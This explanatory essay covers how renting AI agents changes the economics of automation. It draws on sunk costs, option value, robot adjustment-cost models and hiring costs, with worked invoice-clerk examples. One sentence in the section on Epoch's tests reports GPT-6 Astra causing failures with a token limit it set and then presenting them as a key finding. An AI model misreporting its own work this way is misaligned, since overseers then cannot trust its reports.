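# Elastic AI labor and the speed of automation

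## The claim, and the economics needed to judge it

Elastic AI labor is work that AI agents do and that a buyer can increase or cut within minutes, paying only for use. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with tools, under limited supervision. The idea attracts interest because a firm can rent AI agents to replace workers. With older kinds of automation, a firm usually had to buy and install machines, which were hard to resell because few other firms would want them.

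In this invented example, two firms each employ ten clerks to process invoices, at a total cost of $600,000 a year per firm. The first firm buys a machine that does the clerks' work. The machine costs $1.2 million, plus $200,000 to install and $100,000 a year to run. A dealer would buy it back for $400,000, so once it is installed, the firm can't recover the other $1 million by selling it. The machine saves $500,000 a year, so the firm needs two years to earn that $1 million back. If its biggest customer leaves after six months and the invoices stop, the firm will have saved only $250,000, for a net loss of $750,000.

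The second firm rents AI agents to process the same invoices. If its biggest customer leaves, the firm can stop the agents that night and owes only for the work they have already done. It therefore also had much less reason to hesitate before renting them.

### Three propositions

The claim about elastic AI labor packs together three propositions:

(a) Lumpy and sunk capital slowed past automation. Firms replaced workers later than they would have if they could have rented the machines and returned them.

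(b) AI agents lack this friction.

(c) Its absence matters for how much influence humans keep over the economy and the state.

The proposition about influence draws on the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems have served people partly because they needed people's work to run, and that people's influence over them weakens as that need goes away.

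Each proposition can be true or false without the others. Sunk capital may well have slowed past automation, but agents may also require plenty of it in another form. A firm that spends a year connecting its records to an agent and rewriting its procedures cannot resell that work. This is integration cost, which is what a firm spends to fit a technology into its work, including data access, process redesign, checking and training. Alternatively, agents may be free of sunk costs, but something else may have slowed past automation, such as low wages, machines that did not yet work well, or a shortage of people who could run them. In that case, renting agents would remove a cost that never slowed automation much.

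The proposition about human influence is the least tied to the others. Faster automation might leave people with just as much say as slow automation would, if only the eventual extent of automation matters. The proposition could also hold without support from history, because a friction that barely slowed machines built for one narrow task might matter a great deal for a technology that can take on most office work. Read as a conditional (if the friction went, human influence would shrink faster), it could be true even while today's agents still come with heavy sunk costs. It also needs different evidence. Old investment records bear on past automation, and contracts and bills bear on agents, but neither will settle a question about political power.

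### Costs a firm can and cannot get back

Over a given period, a fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces. The clerks' office costs the same rent in a month with 1,000 invoices as in a month with 10,000. A variable cost, such as postage, rises and falls with output. A sunk cost is money already spent that the firm cannot recover by selling what it bought or shutting down.

A fixed cost is sunk only to the extent that the firm cannot recover it. A delivery van is a fixed cost but mostly not a sunk one, because the firm can resell the van for a decent price. The cost of software written for one company's billing rules is entirely sunk. In the example, the firm pays $1.4 million up front for the machine and its installation, and $1 million of that is sunk. Sunk costs make a mistake expensive, which gives a firm a reason to wait.

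Lumpy investment is investment that firms make in rare, large steps because smaller steps are impossible or wasteful. Suppose a machine does the work of ten invoice clerks and isn't sold in smaller sizes. A firm with three clerks has too little work to justify buying it, and a firm with ten must buy the whole machine before trying it on even one clerk's invoices. Lumpy costs are often, but not always, sunk. An airliner is a very lumpy purchase, but it can be resold in an active market. A monthly staff training course is small and easy to cancel, but none of the money spent on it can be recovered once the course is over.

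An adjustment cost is the cost of changing how much of an input a firm uses, on top of the input's price. When a firm hires another clerk, it bears costs beyond the salary, because it has to advertise, interview, and spend some weeks having a colleague fix the newcomer's mistakes. If it dismisses a clerk, it may owe severance pay. Human labor therefore has adjustment costs in both directions, and a comparison that counts such costs only for machines is flawed.

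### What an agent does, and what it costs

A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, while an agent can open the invoice, find the matching order in the firm's records, enter the payment and pass unusual cases to a person. Each step uses inference compute, the computing power that runs trained AI models. One invoice takes a few seconds of chip time. Training the model took far more, which the vendor paid for long before the invoice arrived.

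Vendors charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's strongest public model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, and a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast costs double. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) gives prices of $10 and $50, respectively, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

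Suppose an agent reads 40,000 tokens and writes 5,000 to process one invoice. At Anthropic's prices, the reading costs 32 cents and the writing 20 cents, for a total of 52 cents. If the ten clerks used to handle 500 invoices a day, the agents would cost $260 a day, compared with about $2,400 for the clerks, based on 250 working days a year. The agents' bill would be zero on a day with no invoices and $2,600 on a day with 5,000. Integration costs are extra, and they do not fall to zero when there are no invoices.

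Whether the agents do the job well enough is a separate question. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading lists. That figure overstates how much of an employee's work they could replace, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and a person still had to check and repair the output. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated the failures as a key finding about the models under test.

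Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. Such results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), from the testing organization METR, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

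### What "elastic" means here

Elastic labor is labor that can be increased or reduced quickly. Forlini describes a team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 that took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating it into a form that a computer can check step by step. An earlier, unreleased model had needed 11 days. The model had changed too, so the comparison does not show how much the size of the team contributed. Recruiting 1,000 human specialists for a 30-hour job would take far longer than the job itself. The team was also easy to disband, because nobody had to find the agents other work when the job ended. A firm can count on this flexibility only while other firms leave enough computing capacity available, because the total supply is limited.

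Economists use "elasticity" for two other things, and both turn up constantly in writing about automation. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a price:

price elasticity = (% change in quantity bought) ÷ (% change in price)

If a vendor cuts its token price by 20% and firms buy 30% more tokens, the elasticity is −1.5. The elasticity of substitution between labor and machines measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices move:

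elasticity of substitution = (% change in machines per worker) ÷ (% change in wages relative to the price of machines)

With an elasticity of substitution of 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to machine prices leads firms to use about 20% more machines per worker.

Neither ratio measures how long the response takes. A firm might be very willing to swap clerks for machines but still need ten years to do it, because it wants to wear out its old equipment first. Another firm might be able to start and stop agents in a minute but hardly use them, because the law requires a human signature on every payment.

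Whether AI labor is cheap is a separate question from whether it is elastic. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, name three ways in which AI agents differ from human workers: they can work on several jobs at once, they acquire skills fast, and they have no wage floor. The first two help a buyer change the amount of labor quickly. The third makes the labor cheap, which would attract buyers even if every contract ran for ten years.

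Chiu and colleagues study a simulated gig market, so their results illustrate mechanisms but don't measure what real firms do. In each round, an agent either bids for paid jobs or gives up the chance to bid and trains instead. In the main experiments, the client pays a flat fee for a job and nothing directly for training, so the agent makes the investment. Rented agents are generally similar, in that the vendor and the owner of the data center have bought the equipment the customer uses.

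### How fast, how far, and whether anyone can go back

People arguing about automation can easily confuse its speed, extent and reversibility. In an example with 100 firms that each employ ten clerks, speed is how quickly the firms switch to machines or agents. Extent is how many of the 1,000 jobs are gone once every firm that will ever switch has switched. Reversibility is how easily the firms could go back to employing clerks.

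Removing a friction can speed up automation without changing its extent. Suppose agents can handle the invoices of 80 firms, while the other 20 get invoices so irregular that only people can deal with them. Renting then brings forward the displacement of 800 clerks (displacement is a worker's loss of a job or task because a machine or AI now does it). It does not displace the clerks at the other 20 firms, though a better model might. Epoch's one successful handover fits this pattern. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The model's quality determined whether Epoch could hand over the task, and not having to buy a machine affected, at most, how soon it did so.

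The speed and extent of automation are not perfectly separate. The firm with three clerks would never buy a $1.2 million machine, and neither would a firm that cannot predict next year's orders, but both might rent. For firms like these, removing lumpy and sunk costs increases the extent of automation as well as its speed.

Reversibility is harder to think about, because a sunk cost affects both the decision to automate and the decision to reverse it. Suppose clerks' pay falls by half, so that ten of them cost $300,000 a year. A firm that has not yet bought the machine would now save only $200,000 a year with it, would need five years to earn back the sunk million, and might well keep its clerks. A firm that already owns the machine cannot recover the million. Selling the machine would bring in $400,000, but the clerks would then cost $200,000 a year more than the machine does, so the sale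 makes money only if the machine has less than two years of life left. Otherwise the owner keeps the machine, even though it might never have bought one at these wages. Economists call this hysteresis, a change that persists after its cause has gone.

A firm that rents agents has no such machine to hold on to. It may be able to cancel the agents in a minute and still depend on them as heavily as its neighbor depends on the machine. By the time it wants its clerks back, they may have taken other work or forgotten the procedures, and nobody may have trained their successors. Kulveit and colleagues note that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied, whereas anyone with the computing resources can replicate an AI system.

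## How sunk and lumpy costs delay a switch to machines

A firm can be right to delay buying a machine even when it knows the machine would do the work more cheaply. It may own older equipment that is good enough, doubt that the savings will last, or want to avoid the disruption of switching.

### Keeping equipment the firm already owns

In a 1960 book on productivity, the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter set out a rule for replacing old equipment. As Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008) explain in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, a firm should keep an old plant going as long as the price of its output covers its running costs, such as wages, energy and materials. The plant's original cost is irrelevant because closing the plant won't recover it. A firm will build a new plant only if it expects the price to cover the cost of the capital as well as the running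 costs. It should therefore replace the old plant only when the old plant's running costs exceed the new plant's running and capital costs combined.

Suppose an invoice department owns an old scanning system that will last another ten years. It needs six clerks at $60,000 each and $40,000 of upkeep, so it costs $400,000 a year to run. A new system would need only two clerks and $80,000 of upkeep, or $200,000 a year. But spreading its $1.5 million price over its ten-year life at 10% interest adds $244,000 a year, for a full cost of $444,000. The firm does better to keep the old system and all six clerks, even though the new one would halve the running cost.

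Delaying the switch makes sense only because the old system is a sunk cost. If the firm could sell it for $300,000, the net outlay would drop to $1.2 million, the new system would cost about $395,000 a year, and the firm should switch at once.

Higher wages make the switch happen sooner, because more people work with the old system than with the new one. In the example, the two systems cost the same once clerks' pay has risen about 18%, to $71,000. Salter thought this might explain part of the productivity gap between Britain and the United States. *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model* (Bardhan and Priale, 1996) quotes a passage in which he notes reports that the best plants in the two countries were about equally productive, but that Britain had many more outdated ones. American wages were higher, so old plants there became unprofitable sooner. Salter presented this pattern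 as consistent with his rule, which is weaker evidence than a test would be.

Rashid (1991), in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity*, calls the cost of new equipment "the barrier to the immediate general use of new techniques". But competitors can build new plants even if the owner of an old one doesn't replace it. Their extra output pushes the price down, and the old plant has to close when the price no longer covers its running costs. Rashid's figures for Malaysia suggest how quickly wages can add to this pressure. Between 1978 and 1987, wages slightly more than doubled while producer prices rose about 30%, and the methods in use in 1978 generally needed more labor than those of 1983. These figures are sector averages, so they can't show when any particular firm scrapped its equipment.

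Old equipment also fixes the number of workers a firm needs. Førsund and Hjalmarsson use a model by the economist Leif Johansen in which a firm can choose any mix of labor and machinery before it invests, but can't change the mix afterwards. The firm therefore has to choose based on the wages it expects over the equipment's whole life. If wages turn out higher than it expected, it is stuck with a plant that needs too many workers until scrapping the plant is worthwhile. A firm that rents AI agents can change the mix every month.

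Salter's comparison still applies when a firm rents, because a vendor's fees have to cover the cost of its hardware in the long run. A firm with an old system therefore compares the running cost of the old method with the full cost of the new one. If agents that do the same work cost $444,000 a year in fees, the firm should keep its scanning system and its six clerks. Renting helps here only if it makes the new method cheaper, for example because many customers share the same chips.

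### The value of waiting

A firm with no old equipment may also have a reason to delay. If it buys a machine that it can't resell, it gives up the chance to decide later, when it knows more. The value of that chance is called the option value of waiting. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analyzed the problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later wrote the standard textbook on it.

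Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, give a simple way to derive the answer. Let C be the sunk cost of a project and V the present value of its benefits, which here means all the future savings from a machine. V rises and falls unpredictably, and the firm invests when V first reaches some trigger level V*. A higher trigger gives a larger net gain, V* − C, but the firm will probably have to wait longer for it, so the gain is worth less today. If V starts at V₀ and its percentage changes are random, the firm should choose the trigger that maximizes

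(V₀ / V*)^β × (V* − C)

The term on the left is the average discount for the wait. The best trigger is

V* = β / (β − 1) × C

where β is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0

Here σ is the volatility of the savings, α is their trend and ρ is the discount rate. Dixit and colleagues compare this to a shop setting a price. A higher price earns more on each sale but brings fewer sales, and the best markup over cost depends on how fast sales fall as the price rises.

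Suppose a machine costs $1.5 million, all of it sunk. The discount rate is 10%, and the savings have no trend and a volatility of 20%, so they commonly move by up to a fifth in a year. The equation for β becomes β² − β − 5 = 0, which gives β ≈ 2.79 and a multiple of about 1.56. The firm should therefore wait until the savings are worth $2.34 million. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent saving is worth ten times its yearly amount, so the trigger is about $234,000 a year, compared with $150,000 for simple break-even.

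Buying a machine that saves $200,000 a year would bring a gain of $2 million − $1.5 million = $500,000 now. Waiting for the trigger is worth about $542,000 today, even though the firm might wait a long time or never buy, so the firm does better to wait. It can still buy if the savings grow, and if they collapse it has lost nothing, whereas a firm that had already bought would be left with the machine.

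Suppose the firm can instead get the same work done by renting agents, after a set-up that costs $50,000 and is also sunk. The multiple is still 1.56, because it doesn't depend on the size of the cost. But break-even is now only $5,000 a year in savings after the agents' fees, and the trigger is about $7,800. The extra savings the firm waits for have shrunk from $84,000 a year to $2,800.

| Volatility of savings | β | Multiple of cost | Trigger for a $1.5 million machine | Trigger for a $50,000 set-up |
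|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.25 | $187,500 a year | $6,250 a year |
| 20% | 2.79 | 1.56 | $234,000 a year | $7,800 a year |
| 40% | 1.72 | 2.38 | $357,000 a year | $11,900 a year |

The exact numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the savings last forever and that nothing pulls them back toward a normal level. Dixit and colleagues show that if something does pull them back, the markup is no longer a constant proportion of the cost. Competition doesn't remove the delay for an industry as a whole, even though a rival could take the opportunity from a firm that waits. Rivals who enter in good times limit what an early investor can gain, while the investor still bears the losses in bad times.

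The argument depends on the cost being sunk, because a firm that could return the machine for a full refund would give up nothing by buying it. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reports the usual view that the simple break-even rule is right for a lumpy purchase only when the firm can reverse the purchase.

Real firms seem to hesitate in about this way. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms wait to invest until prices are well above average cost, and that they tolerate long periods of losses before closing. Option value explains both, because closing, like investing, is hard to undo. Other causes, such as trouble borrowing or managers who won't admit a mistake, could produce the same behavior. While a firm waits to invest, it keeps its clerks, whom it can usually let go more cheaply than it can abandon a machine.

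### Saving up changes

Even a firm that is certain about the future may wait if every change has a fixed adjustment cost, which is the same whether the change is large or small. For example, the firm might have to stop office work for a week, rewrite the procedures and retrain everyone, whether it moves one task or twelve from clerks to a machine.

Suppose that one more task becomes suitable for automation each month, and that automating it saves $1,000 a month. Each reorganization costs $72,000, however many tasks it automates. Reorganizing every month would cost $72,000 for each $1,000 added to monthly savings, while reorganizing every five years would give up savings on dozens of tasks. The cheapest interval is 12 months, at which reorganizing costs an average of $6,000 a month and the savings lost to waiting average $5,500 a month. If a reorganization cost $2,000, the best interval would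 be two months, and at $500 the firm would automate each task as soon as it could.

The firm with the expensive reorganizations automates no tasks for a year and then automates twelve at once. Someone watching only the first eleven months might wrongly conclude that it had no interest in automation.

In *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, Abel and Eberly model a firm that faces uncertainty, fixed costs, and a gap between the prices at which it can buy and sell equipment. The firm buys when an extra unit of equipment would be worth more to it than an upper critical value, sells when it would be worth less than a lower one, and does nothing in between. Within that range, a modest fall in machine prices or rise in wages may have no visible effect.

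### With no cost of switching

At the other extreme, switching costs nothing. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) study this case in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. In their model, an organization can split a task in any proportion between human workers and AI agents. Each has a cost that includes an allowance for risk, such as errors, legal trouble or damage to the firm's reputation. If the organization shifts a share δ of the task from a person to an agent, its total cost changes by

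δ × (risk-adjusted cost of the agent − risk-adjusted cost of the person)

If the agent is even slightly cheaper, it should do the whole task, because moving more of the work to it always saves money; if it is more expensive, it should do none of the task. The best allocation therefore stays the same as costs change, until one cost crosses the other and the whole task switches.

In the earlier example, ten clerks handled 125,000 invoices a year for $600,000, or $4.80 each. Their mistakes add an average of 30 cents an invoice, for a total of $5.10. Agents cost 52 cents an invoice, but if their mistakes add an average of $5, the total is $5.52, and the firm leaves every invoice with the clerks. If a better model then cuts the average cost of the agents' mistakes to $4.50, their total falls to $5.02, and the firm moves all the invoices to the agents, saving 8 cents on each.

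That gain is $10,000 a year. A firm facing the $50,000 set-up cost would still switch, because its trigger is $7,800. A firm that had to sink $1.5 million would need to save $1.87 an invoice, so it would keep its clerks until there had been many more improvements of this size.

The sudden switch to machines results partly from the model's simplicity. Costs are exactly proportional to the share of work, so there is never a reason to split a task between people and machines unless their costs tie or a rule requires some human involvement. Banerjee and colleagues note that other cost functions could make the change gradual. They also say that their model can't determine whether replacement in real firms will be sudden, because that depends on how thresholds, switching costs and timing differ across tasks and firms.

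Differences between firms can make overall adoption follow a smooth curve even when each firm switches suddenly. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, each switches overnight when the full cost of agents falls below its own threshold. The thresholds differ because some firms pay higher wages or have messier invoices. They follow a bell curve with an average of $5 an invoice and a standard deviation of $1. If agents cost $7 an invoice at first and the cost falls by $1 a year, about 2 firms have switched at the start, 16 after one year, 50 after two, 84 after three and 98 after four. The total follows the S-curve seen in the spread of many technologies.

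Sunk costs shift this curve later. If every firm waits for the cost to fall one more dollar, adoption happens a year later but the curve keeps its shape. If the extra wait differs from firm to firm, the curve also gets flatter. For example, if the wait varies as widely as the thresholds do, and independently of them, the climb from 16 firms to 84 takes about 2.8 years instead of 2. Removing the sunk costs would make adoption both earlier and faster.

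Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, find a similar result for a whole economy. In their model of American manufacturing after 1869, manufacturers have to build new plants to get new technology, and then need years to learn to use it well. Productivity growth takes several decades to pick up. The transition is almost immediate if manufacturers can adopt new technology without building new plants, or, even when they do need new plants, if they start with no more expertise in the old methods than they would build up in the new economy.

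### Later, but all at once

Lumpy costs delay automation, but they also concentrate it. A firm that must buy a machine big enough to do the work of ten clerks puts off the purchase, perhaps for years, and then replaces all ten at about the same time. Once the firm owns the machine, processing another invoice adds only the running cost, so the firm also moves over work that would never have justified the purchase.

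A firm that rents agents can begin with the simplest invoices, which might be one clerk's worth of work, and hand over more as the agents improve or as it learns to trust them. By the time the other firm buys its machine, the renting firm may have replaced six or seven clerks. Its automation starts earlier and proceeds in smaller steps, which are easier to overlook. They are also easier to absorb, because the firm may be able to avoid layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

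Theory offers some support for this contrast. In *Wait and See*, Stokey (2016) models firms that are uncertain about a future tax rate. They put off irreversible projects until they learn the rate and then carry them out, which produces a temporary boom. *The timing and intensity of investment* (1999) compares lumpy with incremental investment under uncertainty and concludes that either can lead to the larger stock of capital. A firm that waits to make one big purchase can therefore overtake a firm that adds a little at a time.

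Even once the lumps are gone, steps may not always be small. One reason is that firms sometimes choose a large step. Kort, Murto and Pawlina, in *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment*, study a firm that can complete a project all at once, which costs less in total, or in stages, which lets it time each stage separately. They find that uncertainty favors the single step, even though stages offer more flexibility. This is probably because, in volatile conditions, the second stage may become worthwhile soon after the first, so the firm gains little by splitting the project. The same could easily apply to AI agents. If connecting them to a firm's records costs about the same for one task as for twenty, the firm may well automate all twenty together.

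The other is that AI improves in jumps, when vendors release new models. Suppose one release cut the cost of agents in the 100-firm example from $6 to $4 an invoice. Then 68 firms would cross their thresholds on the same day. If they had to buy machines, differences in their finances and in the age of their equipment would spread the switch over years. Firms that can rent could all switch within weeks, if there were enough computing capacity. Each firm might still switch in small steps, but together those steps could add up to a large jump for the economy as a whole.

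### Waiting for better AI

Rapid progress might itself be a reason to wait, even for a firm that rents, because there is less reason to reorganize around this year's agents if next year's will be much better. Atkeson and Kehoe cite the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who thought electricity spread slowly through factories partly because people expected it to keep improving and held off.

Sunk costs can give a firm that buys machines good reason to wait for a better model. Suppose a $1.5 million machine would save $240,000 a year, and the firm knows that next year's model will cost the same and save $350,000. At a 10% discount rate, buying now gains the firm $900,000, while waiting a year gains it $1.82 million in today's money. If the firm buys now, upgrading next year won't be worthwhile, because the extra $110,000 a year is worth only $1.1 million and the second machine costs $1.5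 million. The firm should therefore wait.

A firm that rents agents can use this year's and then switch to next year's, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses $240,000 in first-year savings. Even if the set-up costs $50,000 and the firm has to redo all of it for the new agents, starting now leaves it $190,000 better off. Waiting would be better only if the part of the set-up that the firm couldn't reuse cost more than the first year's savings.

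So the objection holds to the extent that an early start is hard to reverse. A three-year contract with one vendor would make it hard to reverse, and so would procedures that fit only one vendor's agents. Dismissing the clerks might do so most of all, because the firm may not be able to rehire them. A firm that is unsure about its agents therefore has a reason to start using them now and dismiss the clerks later.

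## Why firms kept workers beside cheaper machines

A firm may keep people on a job even if its machines do it for less, because workloads go up and down and the firm can usually add and shed people faster than machines.

Suppose a task needs 100 units of work on quiet days and 200 on busy days, and half of all days are busy. A machine the firm owns costs $8 a day for each unit of capacity, whether it runs or not. A worker costs $10 per unit, but only on days when there is work. The firm needs the first 100 units every day. Machines do them for $800 a day and workers would cost $1,000, so the firm buys machines. The firm needs the other 100 units only on busy days. Machines for this extra work would also cost $800 a day, because the firm would pay for the machines on quiet days too. Workers cost $1,000 on a busy day and nothing on a quiet one, which averages $500 a day, so the firm hires workers.

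An AI agent rented at $8 per unit used would cost an average of $400 a day for those extra units, so it would replace the workers. The agent doesn't have to be as cheap as the machine, because any price below $10 per unit undercuts the workers, however rare the busy days are. Owned machines replace the workers only if more than 80% of days are busy.

### Robots that are cheaper but slow to change

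*Automation and the Future of Work* (Fornino and Manera, 2020), published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2022, turns this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Fornino and Manera deliberately assume the worst for workers. In their model, robots and workers are perfect substitutes, meaning that one robot can always replace a fixed number of workers, and it costs less to run than those workers earn.

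Each firm's revenue depends on a number z, the revenue shock, which moves randomly around a long-run average. A high z means that customers want more, so the firm wants to produce more. It can hire and dismiss workers instantly and for free, and it can switch robots off, but changing the number of robots is expensive. A firm that buys I robots in a year pays

p × I + (ψ/2) × I²

where p is the price of a robot and ψ (psi) is the adjustment-cost parameter. The second term covers installation and reorganization. Because it contains I squared, adding ten robots in one year costs much more than adding one a year for ten years. Selling robots has a similar cost, since the firm has to dismantle the system around them.

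The number of robots a firm will keep has an upper limit. A robot's yearly saving, Ω, is the wages of the workers it replaces minus its running costs. Robots wear out or become obsolete at a rate of δ a year, and ρ is the discount rate. A robot can never be worth more to the firm than Ω/(ρ + δ), the present value of its savings if it replaces workers all the time until it wears out. Even a boom can't push its value higher, because the firm could always hire workers instead.

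The firm buys robots until the last one costs as much as it is worth. The last one costs p + ψI, so the firm never buys more than (1/ψ)(Ω/(ρ + δ) − p) in a year. But if it has R robots, it must replace δR of them each year just to stand still. The stock therefore settles no higher than

R_max = (1/δψ) × (Ω/(ρ + δ) − p)

Suppose a robot saves $18,000 a year, the discount rate is 4% and 8% of robots wear out each year. A robot is then worth at most $150,000. If it costs $50,000 and ψ is $25,000, the firm buys at most four robots a year, and its stock can't stay above 50 robots. If robots were free, that limit would rise only to 75. Halving ψ while robots still cost $50,000 would raise it to 100.

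When demand is so high that 50 robots can't meet it, the firm hires people. In Fornino and Manera's simulations, it hires them for short periods and lets them go when demand falls, so jobs remain but become less secure. Firms demand more labor when revenue is more volatile, because they need a flexible input more often.

Without adjustment costs, the firm would use only robots, since it could match their number to demand at every moment. Steady demand alone may not have this effect. If robots wear out and ψ is high, replacing them costs so much that the firm keeps some workers even when demand is steady.

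This behavior can also mislead people who study individual firms. A firm with growing sales buys robots and hires workers at the same time, so robots seem to accompany job growth, but in the model total employment falls as robots spread. Fornino and Manera point to the same contrast in real data, where firms that automate tend to grow, but industries and regions with more robots tend to employ fewer people.

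### What factory data say about the size of the effect

Buying a robot often costs less than setting it up. Fornino and Manera cite Boston Consulting Group figures for a typical spot-welding robot in an American car plant in 2014. The robot cost about $33,000, while programming, installation, safety barriers, sensors and project management cost about $100,000. Much of that $100,000 pays for work specific to one plant, so a firm can't recover it by selling the robot.

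Another example is Tesla, which tried to automate production of its Model 3 car heavily and then had to hire thousands of workers to clear a backlog of orders. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation a mistake.

To estimate ψ, Fornino and Manera choose the model's parameters so that it reproduces the number of robots per worker in 13 American manufacturing industries in 2010 and 2014. Over those four years, the price of a robot fell from 1.43 times a production worker's annual wage to 1.02 times. Car makers, by far the heaviest users, went from 88 robots per thousand workers to 117. Across all 13 industries, firms bought so few extra robots in response to the lower price that, if the model is right, adjustment costs must be large.

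They then ask what would happen to total manufacturing employment if one parameter improved by 70% and the others stayed the same:

| Change | Fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Robots become 70% cheaper | 0.11% |
| Adjustment costs fall by 70% | about 1% |
| Workers' productivity relative to robots falls by 70% | about 20% |

Lower adjustment costs eliminate about nine times as many jobs as cheaper robots do. This follows from the formula for R_max, the limit on robots. In car making, the calibrated figures imply that a robot's lifetime savings are worth up to 7.7 years of a worker's wages, while its price is only one year's wages. At unchanged wages, cutting that price by 70% raises R_max by about 11%, while cutting the adjustment cost ψ by 70% more than triples it.

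Still, 1% is a small loss, and better robots are by far the largest threat in the table. The loss is small partly because wages fall when an industry sheds workers, which leads other industries to hire them. It is also small because the cut in ψ is only 70%. Since ψ is in the denominator, a 99% cut would raise the limit a hundredfold. The changes also reinforce each other. When adjustment costs are low, employment responds more to a fall in the price of robots, and Fornino and Manera warn of dramatic losses if several changes happen together.

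Outside data give some support to Fornino and Manera's estimate of ψ. Their calibrated model implies that car makers spend about 3.3 times as much on adjustment as on the robots themselves, and Boston Consulting Group figures that they did not use to set ψ give a ratio of 3.0. But the estimate depends on firms having finished adjusting to robot prices in both 2010 and 2014, which they admit is a strong assumption. If firms were just slow to learn about robots, the model would count that delay as an adjustment cost.

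The overall effect on jobs is plausible but on the low side. In the published version, Fornino and Manera (2022) report that one more robot per thousand employees lowers employment by 0.01% to 0.12%, depending on why firms adopted it. A study of American local labor markets by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated a 0.2% fall in the share of people with jobs.

### If robots could be rented

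In Fornino and Manera's model, a firm that could rent robots would match their number to each day's demand and use no labor at all. They add that earlier theories of automation generally assumed a rental market and steady demand, and therefore predicted all-or-nothing outcomes. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar outcome for organizations that can switch freely. Fornino and Manera rejected the assumption of a rental market because factory robots are slow to install and hard to move.

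AI agents fit the assumption much better. A buyer can add them within minutes and stop paying when the work stops. Chiu and colleagues point out that agents are so easy to hire that clients could use them for tasks as small as writing a single program. The model implies that if agents can do a task as well as people and cost less, they will take all of it, including the busy-day work that people used to keep because they were flexible.

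Fornino and Manera do not make this extension of the model themselves. They calibrated the model on mechanical arms in factories and note that this leaves out other technologies. The assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people is the hardest to defend. When Epoch AI tried to hand over its regular work to agents, the best ones did not meet the standard it expects of an employee. Flexibility is of little use to a firm that has to reject the work, so the conclusion applies only to tasks that agents already do well.

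Fornino and Manera observe that firms sometimes rent advanced machines, but that leases often carry penalties for leaving early, so a lease can be treated in the model like a robot the firm owns. A firm that commits to paying for a fixed amount of agent capacity for three years is in much the same position. In the example, it would pay for 200 units every day, and at $8 a unit the busy-day work would again cost $800 a day on average. A vendor that charges by use can keep the price as low as $8 a unit only if it can sell the same capacity to another customer on this firm's quiet days.

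Agents also have integration costs, but unlike ψ, these usually don't rise with the volume of work. Three-quarters of the cost of the welding robot was for things other than the robot, and renting the arm would have saved none of that. A second welding robot also needs its own safety barriers and programming. In contrast, a firm that has connected an agent to its invoices can usually go from 1,000 invoices a day to 10,000 without connecting it again. The set-up cost affects whether the firm uses agents for a task at all, but once the firm has paid it, it has little reason to keep people to handle peaks in work.

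In the example, replacing the busy-day workers with agents saves $100 a day, or $25,000 over 250 working days, which would pay back a $50,000 set-up in two years. For a task a tenth of the size, the same set-up would take 20 years to pay back, and the firm would probably go on hiring people. If a person has to review every invoice, the firm still needs flexible workers to do the extra reviewing on busy days, though probably fewer than before.

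### People are not perfectly flexible either

So far the workers have cost nothing on quiet days, but few real workers are that flexible. In a 1962 article, the economist Walter Oi described labor as a "quasi-fixed factor", because a firm pays wages as it goes but also invests in recruiting and training. He wrote that recruiting and training costs bring "an element of capital" into the use of labor, in a passage reproduced in Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016).

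Oi separated hiring costs, such as advertising and paperwork, which don't make a worker more productive, from training costs, which do. As Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, restates the theory, a firm hires someone only if

value of the worker's output ≥ W + q

where W is the wage and q is the cost of hiring and training, spread over the time the worker is likely to stay. Once the firm has spent that money, it is sunk. The firm then keeps the worker as long as the output is worth more than W alone. This is the same logic as Salter's rule for old equipment, applied to people.

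Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year, and a firm spends $12,000 to recruit and train a replacement who will stay for four years. Ignoring interest, q is $3,000 a year, so a new clerk costs $63,000 a year and an existing one $60,000. If agents can do the work for $61,000 a year, including checking, the firm should keep its current clerk but switch to agents when that clerk leaves. Past training therefore protects current workers but not the people who would have replaced them.

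The protection is also uneven. Oi argued that firms invest most in skilled, highly paid workers, and that training specific to one firm matters only in companies with a thousand or more employees. A routine clerk in a small office has much less protection.

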